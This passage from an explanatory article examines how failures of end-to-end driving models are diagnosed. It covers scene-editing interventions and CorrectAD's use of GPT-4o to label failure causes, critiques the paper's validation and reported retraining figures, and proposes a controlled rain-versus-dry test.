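Scene edits can also take a model outside its training data. When Jeon and colleagues removed all the other vehicles, which should have made driving easier, two of their models left the road more often. They suggest that the models had come to rely on surrounding traffic, because most training scenes contained several vehicles. If removing a vehicle changes the outcome, the engineer should also try removing an irrelevant one as a control.

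### Asking a model for the cause

*CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, instead of an intervention to explain why an end-to-end model failed. GPT-4o receives images from six cameras with the driving model's output drawn on them. It first classifies the cause as foreground, background or weather, then describes it in a sentence. The system uses this description to generate similar training videos and retrains the driving model on them.

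GPT-4o's choice of category matched expert labels 91.85% of the time, but those labels cover only 27 failures, and the team derived the three categories from the same 27. The categories also don't correspond to modules. A "weather" failure could mean that rain kept the perception module from detecting a car or that the control module couldn't stop the vehicle on a wet road.

One published example shows why agreement with experts isn't enough. The driving model's planned path led to a collision in the rain, and both the experts and GPT-4o blamed a slippery road. But the vehicle never drives the planned path in these nuScenes tests, so its tyres can't have slipped. A test counts as a failure when the planned path comes too close to another object in the recording.

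Retraining reduced UniAD's failures on the nuScenes validation set from 22 to 14 over three rounds. Four of those 14 were new in the last round. The paper reports that retraining corrected 62.5% of failures, which doesn't match these counts. That figure may instead be the share left uncorrected, since 10 of the previous 16 failures remained after the last round. Either way, extra training videos can improve a model even if the stated cause of its failures is wrong.

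A better test would change only the supposed cause. The team's video generator can already alter the weather, so they could generate the same scene in rainy and dry conditions, with every vehicle in the same place. If the planned path leads to a collision in the rainy version but not in the dry one, rain is a plausible cause. Both versions have to be generated because the model might plan differently on artificial video than on real video.
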